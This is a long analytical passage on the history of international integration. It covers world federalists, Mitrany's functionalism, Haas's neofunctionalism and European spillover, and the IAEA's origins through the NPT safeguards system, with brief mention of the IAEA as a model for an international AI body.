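Clark belonged to the minimalists, who wanted a world government with only the powers it needed to prevent war. Several smaller groups formed United World Federalists, the main American organisation, in 1947, and it was also minimalist. Minimalists reasoned that every additional power would give someone another reason to refuse to join. An American senator might agree to inspectors in missile plants but not to a world parliament that could set immigration rules, and the Soviet Union would reject one that could interfere with its economic system.

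The Chicago committee were maximalists. Borgese and his colleagues held that peace without justice would not last, because a world police force would protect a very unequal distribution of land and wealth. People in poor or colonised countries would have little reason to join a government that promised only to keep things as they were.

Federal Union had been through a similar argument in Britain. *From laissez-faire to supranational planning*, a history of its economic debates, calls the two positions "Federation Pure and Simple" and "Federation Plus". Supporters of the first thought a central force strong enough to stop wars between states was sufficient. Supporters of the second wanted supranational planning and welfare rights for every citizen. *Socialism and federation*, a Federal Union tract of the time, treated control of tariffs, migration and currency as powers that most federalists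 wanted but that a federation could exist without. Whether the federation also ran public works and set labour standards would depend on how hard socialists pressed for this.

The economists Friedrich Hayek and Barbara Wootton both supported federation but expected opposite things from it. According to EPICENTER's *The past and future of European federalism* (2024), Hayek's federation would have dealt only with defence, foreign policy and free movement within a common market. In a 1939 essay, he argued that such a market would shrink government overall, because member states could not protect their own industries once goods and workers could cross borders, and a federal parliament of many nations would seldom agree on which industries to protect. Wootton wanted the federal government to do the planning that states no longer could. Rosenboim's *Barbara Wootton, Friedrich Hayek and the debate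 on democratic federalism* (2014) follows the dispute through the 1940s.

Federal Union moved left during the war and lost the support of well-placed allies such as William Beveridge and Lionel Curtis as a result. This is some evidence for the minimalists' view that every extra power loses votes. But the minimalists in America did not win either, and the maximalists had a point about which countries would want to join. Clark and Sohn themselves added a World Development Authority to their plan to help poorer countries.

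### Mitrany's case against federation

A minimalist world government would have had one task, like one of Mitrany's agencies, but he still opposed it because he disliked the form of a world government as well as its size. In May 1948, two days before European federalists and statesmen met at a congress in The Hague, he used *Pan-Europe — a distant hope* (Mitrany, 1948) to tell German newspaper readers what a federal structure would mean for the continent. He criticised federalism most fully in *The Prospect of Integration: Federal or Functional* (Mitrany, 1965). He thought European federalists were "so fascinated by a readily convenient formula" that they had not asked how it worked in existing federations, or whether those had begun in circumstances anything like Europe's.

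Mitrany's main objections were that a federation is territorial, closed and rigid. It is territorial because its powers all stop at the same border, whatever the natural extent of each task. Rosenboim notes that he distinguished geographic unions from ideological ones, such as the union of democracies that the American journalist Clarence Streit campaigned for. Mitrany thought that neighbours need not have much in common and that democracies differ more than they admit. A union that rests on democratic government is also in trouble as soon as one member stops being democratic. The European Union's long dispute with Hungary over its courts and press illustrates this problem, although the Union did not break up over it.

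Mitrany expected a federation to be closed because it has to create a common identity to survive. Its leaders would be busy reconciling their own peoples, with little attention left for the rest of the world. E-IR quotes his fear that union would "shrink Europe back within the narrow comforts of her own walls". His job at Unilever, which brought him into contact with the colonial world, may have sharpened this concern. He later said the experience had made him more sceptical of a federal world democracy. He may have had in mind plans like Brailsford's, which would have passed sovereignty over the members' African colonies to the federation, which would train them for self-government as quickly as it could.

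The European Community was only partly closed to outsiders. It put a common tariff around itself and protected its farmers heavily. In 1987 it rejected Morocco's application because Morocco is not in Europe, which would not have mattered to a shipping board. Yet it also grew from six members to more than two dozen. Mitrany had warned that each new member would make political union less likely, and he was partly right, but the same growth weakens his case that the Community was closed.

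Fear as well as law made federations rigid. In a federation, Mitrany wrote, "any addition to the central function alters the balance with cumulative and permanent effect". Members know this, so they fight over every transfer and make the constitution hard to amend. But governments can give a technical agency another job without renegotiating the overall division of power.

### What the federalists answered

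Federalists answered the charge of rigidity by saying that leagues are the rigid form. The Streit Council, which carries on Clarence Streit's work, argues that changing a league's treaty takes the consent of every member, so a league preserves a balance of power that has long since passed. Rhode Island's veto in 1782 is a good example. The European treaties are a strong counterexample, since governments have unanimously made large changes to them five times since 1986. Change seems to depend on whether the members want it, and a federation's advantage is that it can act when a few of them do not.

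The more serious reply was that states leave agencies alone to allocate radio frequencies, but take charge themselves when the subject is money, borders or arms. A 1990 paper from IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, claimed that Europe needed common government of its economy, ecology and security, and observed that states were defending their sovereignty so well that even the single market was unfinished after four decades. openDemocracy's *The supposed failure of European federalism*, written after the Greek debt crisis, went further and claimed that a monetary union could not survive without a fiscal union and a democratic government. More than a decade later the euro has survived without either, though during the crisis the European Central Bank had to do things that its founders had not clearly authorised.

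Part of the same reply concerned accountability, and whom people could vote out if an agency did acquire real power. Mitrany answered that UN agencies have their own assemblies and listen to voluntary organisations, and that Britain's nationalised industries ran without daily parliamentary control. The British comparison weakens his case, because Parliament could have abolished the coal and rail boards at any time, even though it left them alone, and no body has comparable power over an international agency.

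Federalists and functionalists overlapped despite their quarrel. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who had worked on the Chicago draft with her husband, later helped to design a regime for the oceans and came to want a world federalism based on functional communities rather than territory. Reho (2020), in *The Four 'Classical Federalisms'*, counts the French planner Jean Monnet as a technocratic federalist and thinks that he and Spinelli influenced European integration more than anyone else. Scholars have called Monnet's method "functional federalism", a phrase that Martinico (2024) admits could sound like a contradiction. Monnet began with the Coal and Steel Community and hoped it would lead to a federation.

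### World federation in Congress and at the UN

The world federalists came closest to official support in the United States. In June 1949 members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution that American foreign policy should aim to develop the United Nations into "a world federation open to all nations". The proposal was minimalist, giving the federation "defined and limited powers" to keep the peace through world law. More than a hundred members sponsored the resolution, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. Committees held hearings in 1949 and 1950, but the State Department did not support it and neither chamber voted on it.

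Conditions were already poor for the federalists by the end of 1949. The American proposal for an international atomic authority had stalled at the UN, and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August. After the Korean War began in June 1950, many Americans came to see a world government as something they might have to share with the enemy, and some state legislatures that had endorsed the idea withdrew their support.

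World federalists also hoped to revise the UN Charter. Many smaller countries had disliked the veto in 1945, and the founders offered them Article 109, which allows for a conference to review the Charter. If none had met within ten years, the question would automatically go on the General Assembly's agenda. Clark and Sohn wrote their revised Charter with such a conference in mind. In 1955 the Assembly decided that one should take place "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to choose the time. The committee kept putting the matter off, and the conference has never met.

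Campaigners have recently taken up Article 109 again. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the General Assembly in September 2024 that the Charter had never been comprehensively reformed, and the Article 109 Coalition, a group of organisations, is pressing governments to call the conference. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can call it, and no permanent member can veto the call. But changes take effect only if two-thirds of UN members ratify them, including all five permanent members, who would have to agree to any loss of their veto. A conference could air the arguments in public, which some campaigners value in itself, but its proposals would still face Hamilton's problem of unanimous consent.

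### Europe's constitutions

The federalists' best chance in Europe came from a plan for a common army. After the Korean War began, the United States wanted West Germany to rearm. France did not want another German army and proposed a European one instead. Six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. Spinelli saw that a common army would make it hard to avoid the question of who would command it. He helped persuade Italy's prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, to press for a clause that opened the way to an elected assembly and a federal structure.

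An assembly of parliamentarians from the six countries then drafted a treaty for a European Political Community and adopted the text in March 1953. Under it, voters would elect a Peoples' Chamber of 268 members, and national parliaments would choose a Senate of 87. The Senate would elect the head of a European executive, and the new body would absorb the coal and steel institutions and the army. The governments were much less keen than the parliamentarians and kept the draft under negotiation.

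Four of the six countries ratified the defence treaty. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly refused, by 319 votes to 264, even to debate it, which also ended the plan for a political community. Gaullists opposed giving up the French army, communists opposed arming Germany against the Soviet Union, and other parties were split. By then Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 with its own army, the outcome France had started the project to prevent.

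Spinelli tried again thirty years later as a member of the European Parliament, which adopted his draft treaty for a European Union in 1984 by 237 votes to 31. The governments did not take it up and instead agreed in 1986 on a more modest treaty that concentrated on the single market.

The next attempt came in 2004, when the EU's governments signed a Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe. A convention of politicians had drafted it. French voters rejected the treaty on 29 May 2005, with 55 per cent against, and Dutch voters did the same three days later, with more than 61 per cent against. The governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which came into force in 2009.

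E-IR's essay attributes the defeat largely to the word "constitution" and its federal associations, and notes that Lisbon was not very different in substance. But Lisbon's success does not show that the French and Dutch had objected merely to a name, because only Ireland held a referendum on it, and Irish voters rejected it before accepting it a year later. In European Commission surveys after the 2005 referendums, French opponents talked most about jobs and Dutch opponents about a lack of information. The rejected text was also not very federal, since it gave the Union no army and no general power to tax, and every member had to ratify it. Federalists can reasonably say that voters have never been offered a real federal constitution, and that the governments' way around the result was just the sort of thing federalists had warned about.

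### Federations that lasted, and Riker's condition

About twenty-five countries are federations today. *Comparative Federalism* distinguishes federation, a kind of state, from federalism, the thinking that promotes it. Most federations owe little to a federalist movement. The American federation came from politicians who had tried a league and found that it did not work. The old confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, but the convention of 1787 declared that nine could start the new government among themselves, and that elected conventions would decide instead of the state legislatures. Rhode Island held out until 1790, then joined by two votes after Congress threatened to treat it as a foreign country for trade.

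Switzerland had been a loose league of cantons for centuries. In December 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance, and in November 1847 the majority defeated them in a war that lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The winners wrote a federal constitution the next year. Several of the defeated cantons voted against it and had to join anyway.

In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), the American political scientist William Riker looked for what such cases had in common. He described a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to control more territory, or to meet a threat, and cannot or will not conquer their neighbours. Those who accept it give up some independence because they want protection from an outside military or diplomatic threat, or a share in an opportunity for expansion. Riker claimed that both motives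 are always present when a federation forms, but not that they are enough to produce one.

The United States fits Riker's condition well. In 1787 Hamilton's list of national humiliations included the forts that Britain still held on American soil and Spain's closure of the Mississippi. Switzerland fits less well, because the war that produced its constitution was among the Swiss themselves, although Austria and France had sympathised with the Catholic cantons and might have intervened. Australia is harder still to fit. Its colonies federated in 1901 under the protection of the British navy, and Riker had to rely on fairly distant worries about Germany and Japan. A condition as broad as "threat or opportunity" could fit nearly every state at nearly any time.

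The failed cases support Riker's claim better. Britain encouraged its Caribbean colonies to form a West Indies Federation in 1958, when nobody was threatening them. The federation formed, which counts against Riker if one takes him literally, but it collapsed in 1962 after Jamaicans voted to leave. The European Defence Community failed despite a threat. The six governments feared the Soviet Union, but they already had American protection, so they could refuse the bargain and stay safe. Similarly, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU's members have agreed to borrow jointly for weapons but have kept their separate armies.

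Riker's bargain works only if politicians fear something outside the union more than they fear their partners in it. A world federation would have no outsiders to unite against. Federalists of the 1940s argued that the atomic bomb had taken the place of an outside enemy because it threatened everyone. But the bombs belonged to the prospective members. Americans in 1950 feared Soviet weapons, and most thought a constitution that gave the Soviet Union a vote over American weapons would increase the danger.

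## Does cooperation on one task lead to authority over the next?

Mitrany's theory did not explain who would push governments from one shared task to the next. Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, tried to explain this. *The Uniting of Europe* (Haas 1958) examines the first years of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had put their coal and steel under a common authority. Scholars call the theory he built on this case neofunctionalism.

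### People with something to gain

In Mitrany's theory, cooperation spreads mainly because it is needed. Haas thought that it spreads when interest groups, political parties and officials see a gain in spreading it. On the river that three countries share, barge owners would ask for common customs forms because border delays cost them money, and the commission's director would offer to draft the forms because the extra work would bring her a larger budget, whether or not any of them cared about peace.

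Haas described integration as a process in which such people "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". Leon Lindberg, who applied the theory to the European Economic Community, gave a more cautious description that left out loyalties. Neither paid much attention to the general public, which they expected to go along with what its leaders arranged.

Scholars disagree about how certain Haas was that cooperation would spread from one task to the next. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, hold that in 1958 he thought the spread more or less automatic and predicted a European political community within the twelve years allowed for completing the common market. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, maintain that he set no timetable and that critics who saw one misread him. Philippe Schmitter,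 a former student of Haas, is an author of both texts. *Transformations in World Politics* relies on a book Haas published in 1964, when he had become more careful. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, also thinks that later readers made the theory more rigid than it was.

### Three kinds of spillover

*Spillover* is the process by which integration in one sector creates pressure to integrate another. Later writers distinguished three kinds by where the pressure comes from.

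*Functional spillover* happens when an agency cannot do its first job properly unless governments also integrate a related sector. The six governments ended tariffs on coal in 1953, but their railways still charged a second set of terminal fees when a load crossed a frontier, as though it had begun a new journey. Coal from the Ruhr therefore cost more to send to a French steelworks than to a German one the same distance away. Governments had to agree on through rates for rail freight to get the full benefit of a common market in coal, and they did so in 1955.

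*Political spillover* occurs when parties, firms and unions come to see their interests differently. West Germany's Social Democrats voted against the Coal and Steel Community but for the Economic Community in 1957. Haas argued that membership of the Coal and Steel Community had changed how such groups saw their interests. That is plausible, but Kurt Schumacher, the party leader who had fought the first treaty hardest, had also died, and France had given up the Saar, a coal region whose separation from Germany had been one of the party's main grievances.

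*Cultivated spillover* comes from the agency's own officials. Haas thought an independent mediator could get governments beyond lowest-common-denominator agreements by bundling subjects, so that each felt it had gained something in return for what it gave up. In the early 1960s the European Commission, the Economic Community's executive, tied the farm policy that France wanted to the industrial free trade that West Germany wanted. It also preferred to deal with Europe-wide associations, which gave national farmers' unions a reason to organise at that level.

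### From coal to a common market

The six governments created the Coal and Steel Community by treaty in 1951. Its executive, the High Authority, could tax, fine, and give orders to coal and steel firms without going through their governments. Jean Monnet, its first president, wanted atomic energy to come next. In March 1957 the six signed two treaties in Rome, one creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the other the Economic Community, which would remove tariffs on nearly all goods.

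Euratom fits functional spillover fairly well, since atomic power and coal are both sources of energy. The Economic Community fits it less well, because the coal trade did not need a common market in unrelated goods such as shoes. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, proposed the general market because he thought integrating one sector at a time was the wrong method, and because his country depended on trade.

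The Coal and Steel Community probably contributed experience to the Rome treaties rather than technical pressure. Ministers and officials had worked together in it for several years, and the drafters of the treaties copied its arrangement of executive, council, assembly and court. But they gave the new Commission less power to act alone than the High Authority had, because the governments had learned that they disliked that much independence.

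The High Authority, the agency that began the chain, gained little power for itself. When unsold coal piled up at the pits, it asked in 1959 to use its treaty's emergency powers, including production quotas. The governments of the three largest members refused, and each dealt with its own mines. The governments let the treaty expire in 2002.

### Why Euratom stayed small

Monnet had thought Euratom more promising than the European Economic Community. It had one technical task, experts could run it, and none of the six member countries could easily afford the research alone.

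But France was building an atomic bomb and did not want its partners to have a say over the materials. It first tested a bomb in 1960. Under the Euratom treaty, a common agency had the sole right to sign contracts for nuclear fuel, but France bypassed the agency in the 1960s, and the Community's court ruled against it in 1971. The commercial case for a joint effort weakened at the same time. Oil was cheap again after the Suez crisis of 1956, and American firms were selling proven reactors and the enriched uranium to run them, while Euratom was still developing its own design.

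The Economic Community and Euratom differed mainly in who stood to gain from integration. As tariffs fell, exporters in every member country found new customers and wanted the remaining tariffs removed. The governments completed the customs union in July 1968, eighteen months early. In atomic energy, each large member had a national commission with its own laboratories and favoured suppliers, and these stood to lose contracts to a joint programme. The organised interests on which Haas relied were therefore present in both cases, but in atomic energy they opposed integration. In 1967 Euratom's executive merged into the Commission. Euratom still inspects nuclear material and pays for research, but it never built the common industry Monnet had in mind.

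### The empty chair

The Economic Community had its own crisis in 1965. Commission president Walter Hallstein put together a package much like those Haas had described. It offered France the secure funds it wanted for the farm policy, together with an independent income for the Community and more say for the European Parliament over the budget, neither of which President Charles de Gaulle wanted. The talks broke down on the night of 30 June, and France kept its ministers away from the Council for seven months. De Gaulle also objected to the next stage of the treaty, which would have let the Council decide many more questions by majority from January 1966.

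At Luxembourg that month, the ministers ended the boycott with a statement that recorded their disagreement. France held that whenever a member's very important interests were at stake, talks must go on until everyone agreed, and the other five did not accept this. In practice governments mostly avoided outvoting one another for the next twenty years, so France had in effect taken back a power that all six parliaments had approved.

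But de Gaulle faced pressure at home. The main French farmers' union urged its members to vote against him in the presidential election of December 1965, and he did not get the first-round win he had expected. France returned to the Council the next month, and the farm policy got its funding in 1966. French farmers could punish their government at the polls for leaving an arrangement that paid them. But they had no reason to fight for a stronger Commission, and de Gaulle successfully resisted one.

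### The single market, the currency and the crises

Integration picked up again in the mid-1980s. Heads of large firms such as Philips lobbied for a market without internal barriers. The Commission, now under Jacques Delors, drew up a list of nearly three hundred measures to be passed by the end of 1992. In the Single European Act of 1986, governments agreed to pass most of them by majority vote. Business leaders and officials acted as Haas would have expected, but governments also had their own reasons. In 1983 France had given up trying to revive its economy on its own, and Margaret Thatcher wanted open markets enough to accept a voting rule she disliked.

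The single market created pressure for cooperation on matters much closer to the core of the state, such as border control. Niemann and Schmitter regard border policy as a strong case of functional spillover. If people can cross internal frontiers unchecked, each country depends on the others to control the outer one, and someone refused asylum in one country can try the next. Governments moved towards common rules on visas and asylum, though Britain and Ireland kept their own border checks. In September 2015 a majority of EU governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost. Hungary took none, although the need was obvious and the decision was legally binding.

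A similar argument applied to money. Once governments freed the movement of capital in 1990, a country that wanted a fixed exchange rate with the German mark had to follow German interest rates. France and others preferred a common central bank in which they would have a vote. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 committed most members to a single currency, which some called the "mother of all spillovers". But Britain, Denmark and Sweden kept their own currencies and stayed in the single market, so the market did not strictly require the euro.

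German reunification in 1990 also strongly influenced the timing, because it made Germany's neighbours anxious to bind it more closely. Ruggie and colleagues accept this but treat it as support for Haas, since governments with an old-fashioned fear about power chose to deal with it through deeper integration. That seems partly fair, because the Community gave France an option it would not have had in 1920, but the fear came from outside the Community.

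During the debt crisis that began in Greece, governments found that they could not easily share a currency while each supervised its own banks, because a failing bank could drag down its government and then threaten the others. In 2012 they agreed to give the European Central Bank supervision of the largest banks, which is one of the clearest cases of functional spillover. They were slower to give up control over their taxpayers' money. The permanent rescue fund they set up that year, under a separate treaty, allotted votes in proportion to the capital each country paid in, which gave Germany a veto. A common deposit insurance scheme, which the Commission proposed in 2015, had still not been adopted a decade later.

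### Tests outside Europe

Haas wanted to know whether an agency with worldwide membership would set off the same process. In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) he examined the International Labour Organization (ILO), which has drawn up conventions on working conditions since 1919. It looked like a favourable case because it was old, its subject was close to the social forces that had driven integration in Europe, and its members send delegates from employers and unions as well as from governments. He had planned to compare it with the UN's food and agriculture agency, but his family left Geneva early after his young son developed bronchitis, according to the book's reissue (Ruggie et al., 2008).

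Haas coded more than forty years of labour conventions to look for signs that the organisation's work had changed what its members wanted. He also studied its staff, the independence of its director, and its handling of human rights and trade-union freedom. The conventions had become a meaningful body of labour law, but he found few of the effects the theory predicted. Governments, employers and unions did not share enough aims for the director to lead them, and they tended to agree only on uncontroversial technical services.

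The Cold War made this worse. When the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, Western employers protested that a Soviet factory manager was not an employer. The United States left in 1977, complaining among other things that political disputes had taken over the organisation's work. The ILO lost a quarter of its budget, and the United States did not return until 1980. Over the decades the ILO's scope widened, but its depth, as defined earlier, hardly changed.

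Haas was also curious about new trading blocs in Latin America and hired Schmitter to study them. The Central American Common Market, founded in 1960, quickly raised trade among its five members, but Honduras thought it was getting a poor share of the gains. In 1969 Honduras fought a short war with El Salvador, mainly over migration and land, and it left the market soon afterwards. The growth in trade had not made the governments more willing to settle such disputes.

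Sewell (1966), in *Functionalism and World Politics*, tested Mitrany's original version of functionalism on four bodies that financed development: the World Bank, its two offshoots for private investment and for cheap loans, and the UN Special Fund. He asked whether functionalist ideas explained each body's history better than other accounts would. According to Baehr's (1967) Dutch review of the book, all four had gained members and spent much more money, as functionalists would expect. But the members had not changed their attitudes to the problem of poverty, and Cold War motives counted for more with them than development did. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed the World Bank, which did fairly well largely because its weighted votes let a few Western countries run it.

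Sewell blamed functionalists for their "inadequate consideration of the nature and operation of politics". He acknowledged that the programmes were young and that studying four bodies in a single field gave a limited view. His finding still looks sound sixty years later. The World Bank is far larger than in 1966, but its richest members still hold a share of the votes out of proportion to their populations.

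### Revising the theory

Schmitter concluded that spillover was only one of several possible outcomes when a common agency ran into difficulties, and he named the others. Most of them have happened within or alongside one organisation, as the European examples below show.

| Outcome | What happens to scope and depth | European example |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Both grow | The single market led to common rules on visas and asylum |
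| Spill-around | Governments cover more subjects through separate bodies that they control | The European Space Agency (1975), outside the Community |
| Build-up | Depth grows and scope does not | The EU's court gained the power to fine members that ignore its judgments (1992 treaty) |
| Muddle-about | Neither changes | Euratom's research carried on under short-term programmes after 1968 |
| Spill-back | Members withdraw from commitments | Governments stopped outvoting one another after 1966 |

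These categories describe the history better than the original theory did, but they are less useful for prediction because they don't specify when an agency will grow, stall or shrink. Schmitter and Arne Niemann have each tried to specify the conditions, and Niemann stresses that a functional pressure has an effect only if people find it compelling. That accounts for the British and Swedish decisions on the euro, though it is easier to identify who found a pressure compelling after the event than to predict who will.

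Haas gave up on neofunctionalism in the 1970s and twice called it obsolescent in print. Ruggie and colleagues name de Gaulle as the simplest explanation for his change of mind. Haas had also come to think that regional integration was too small a subject when the whole world economy was becoming interdependent. After the revival of the 1980s and 1990s, he partly reversed himself. In a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe*, finished a few weeks before his death in 2003, he judged that later revisions had made the theory "no longer obsolescent".

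The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik thinks governments were in charge throughout. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998) he studied five major bargains, from the Treaty of Rome to Maastricht. He argued that governments mostly pursued the economic interests of their own producers, that those that needed a deal less got better terms, and that they delegated powers to make their promises to one another believable. On this view the Commission was useful but rarely decisive. Neofunctionalists object that anyone who studies only treaty conferences will find governments in control, because that is where governments meet to decide things. Events between conferences also affected what governments had left to decide.

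In 2009 Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks turned to voters, whom both sides had neglected. For decades most voters had neither known nor cared much about integration, which left interest groups and officials free to pursue it. Hooghe and Marks argued that this "permissive consensus" became a "constraining dissensus" once voters began to see Europe as a question of national identity. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty in 1992, the French and Dutch rejected the constitution in 2005, and the British voted to leave in 2016. An agency that gains power over things people care about attracts their attention, so Haas's process may produce its own opposition. That opposition does not always prevent further transfers of power, since governments moved bank supervision to the central bank during an angry public debate about the euro.

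### What Europe had

Europe's agencies could rely on courts open to private parties. In 1963 a Dutch importer, Van Gend en Loos, complained that the Netherlands had raised the duty on a chemical from West Germany in breach of the Rome treaty. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments opposed the claim. The Community's court ruled that individuals could invoke the treaty in their national courts, a principle known as *direct effect*, and a year later it ruled that Community law prevails over national law. From then on, a government that wanted to ignore the treaty often had to defy its own judges. The ruling is also a problem for Moravcsik's view, because half the members had argued against it. No comparable system exists worldwide. At the World Trade Organization only governments can bring a case, and in 2019 the United States disabled its appeals body by blocking the appointment of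 judges.

Firms in every member country stood to lose if they were shut out of the shared market. Some worldwide agencies also control access to something valuable, as the World Bank does with its loans. The ILO did not, because it couldn't open a market to countries that adopted its conventions or close one to countries that ignored them.

The six founding members of the European Community were democracies with free unions, business associations and competing parties. Haas's mechanism depends on such groups putting pressure on their own governments, and in much of the world they are weak or answer to the state. The economies of the six were also growing fast in the 1950s and 1960s, which made losses easier to bear, and the Community later paid large sums to its poorer regions. No world budget exists on a similar scale, and even in Europe integration slowed when growth fell in the 1970s.

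Finally, the United States protected all six members. It backed the coal and steel plan from the start, lent the High Authority $100 million in 1954, and kept an army in West Germany. French ministers could let German steelworks recover because American troops would protect France if that proved to be a mistake. No outside power can give the United States, China and Russia the same assurance, because each fears the other two most.

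## How much authority has the IAEA gained over nuclear activity?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is a hard test of Mitrany's idea. It has a single task and nearly worldwide membership, but that task concerns the weapons governments are least willing to let anyone else control. The agency began by counting small amounts of uranium at sites its members chose to show it, and it now has the right in most countries to look for undeclared material. Campaigners for an international AI body often name it as their model, though governments created it only after failing to agree on something much stronger.

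### The agency nobody built

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee to work out how governments could jointly control atomic energy. Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal led it (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Mitrany admired. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the plan, and the committee finished its report in March.

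*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argued that it would not be enough for governments to renounce the bomb and accept inspections. A uranium mine that feeds a power station looks the same as one that feeds a bomb factory, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the ore. The report proposed making an Atomic Development Authority the only lawful owner of uranium and thorium mines, refineries, separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone else who opened a mine would then be breaking the rules whatever their purpose, since "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

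Safer work, such as research with small reactors and the production of medical isotopes, would stay in national hands. The Authority would license this work and lease out fuel it had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Its scientists would visit as advisers and notice anything odd. The consultants expected this to work better than a pure inspectorate, which would struggle to recruit people who understood the latest research. They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil.

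Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 and added penalties. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. He wanted punishment to be certain and swift, because he thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. He mentioned that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. Hamilton and the later world federalists asked for the same thing.

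Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He proposed that governments first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. Baruch had proposed that the Americans give up their bombs in stages once the controls worked. His plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and abandon its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have left the United States with only a promise in return for giving up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

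The veto clause made agreement even harder. Time magazine reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic." Acheson thought the clause added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule.

The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried the approach Mitrany would have advised, steering the talks towards technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely. In September a committee of scientists, including Soviet members, found no technical reason why control could not work. The finding did not help, because the governments were arguing about which of them would be vulnerable to the others until controls were in place. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls the plan a dead letter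 by early 1947.

Perhaps neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted the plan very much. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, and Byrnes regarded the American monopoly as a trump card. The University of Maryland writes in the introduction to its collection of Soviet documents that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know less about the Soviet side, but they call the failure "overdetermined". They are probably right, since the quarrel over who should disarm first would have remained even without the veto clause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of papers that compare AI with atomic energy,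 finds that researchers mostly take the episode as a warning.

### Help in return for inspection

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to hand over. On 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower presented a smaller proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, to the UN General Assembly. Governments that had nuclear material would contribute some of it to a common bank, and a new agency would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The agency would own no mines or plants, and no country would have to give up its weapons. Molotov correctly pointed out to the Americans that the reactors would produce plutonium, which is why the agency needed inspectors.

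The agency's Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. Article XII gives inspectors access to any place, person or record that bears on a project they are checking. However, they could check only projects that the agency had supplied or that a government chose to submit. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha had objected during the negotiations that inspection would fall on countries that needed foreign help and spare those with their own uranium. Few countries turned out to need the agency's help. The United States preferred to supply reactors directly under its own agreements, and the agency's bank of nuclear material was little used.

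The Statute also gave the Board of Governors the power to judge breaches. The Board now has 35 member countries, and those with the most advanced nuclear industries have permanent places in practice. It takes most decisions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. If the Board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can cut off the agency's help, suspend the country's membership rights and report it to the UN Security Council. The founders therefore gave Baruch half of what he had wanted, because a majority can find any member in breach, including a great power's ally, but severe penalties have to come from the Council, where the veto still applies.

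In 1961 the Board adopted its first rules for *safeguards*, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. The rules covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output, and inspectors saw only the reactors and fuel named in an agreement. Over the next seven years the Board extended the rules to larger reactors, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and plants that make new fuel. The Board could do this largely because the Soviet Union, which had at first fought safeguards, began to support them in 1963. Moscow worried that West Germany might get the bomb, and inspections were one way to prevent it.

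### All the material in a country

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, expanded what inspectors could check far more. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. In return, these members were promised access to civil nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations by the five on disarmament.

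Inspectors could now follow uranium through a country's entire declared industry, including the parts it had built without foreign help. The governments that would be subject to these *comprehensive safeguards* negotiated the details in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would slow down their plants or take commercial secrets while their American and British competitors were not inspected. They obtained a rule that confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant, and the United States and Britain offered to open some of their own civil plants to inspection. The agency could ask for a *special inspection* elsewhere if it was not satisfied, but it did not use that power for twenty years.

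### How to count uranium

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that comes in and goes out, and about once a year measures everything on the premises. Inspectors check the books, measure samples for themselves, and put seals on containers and cameras over storage areas so that they don't have to recount material nobody has touched. Then they work out how much is missing:

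material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

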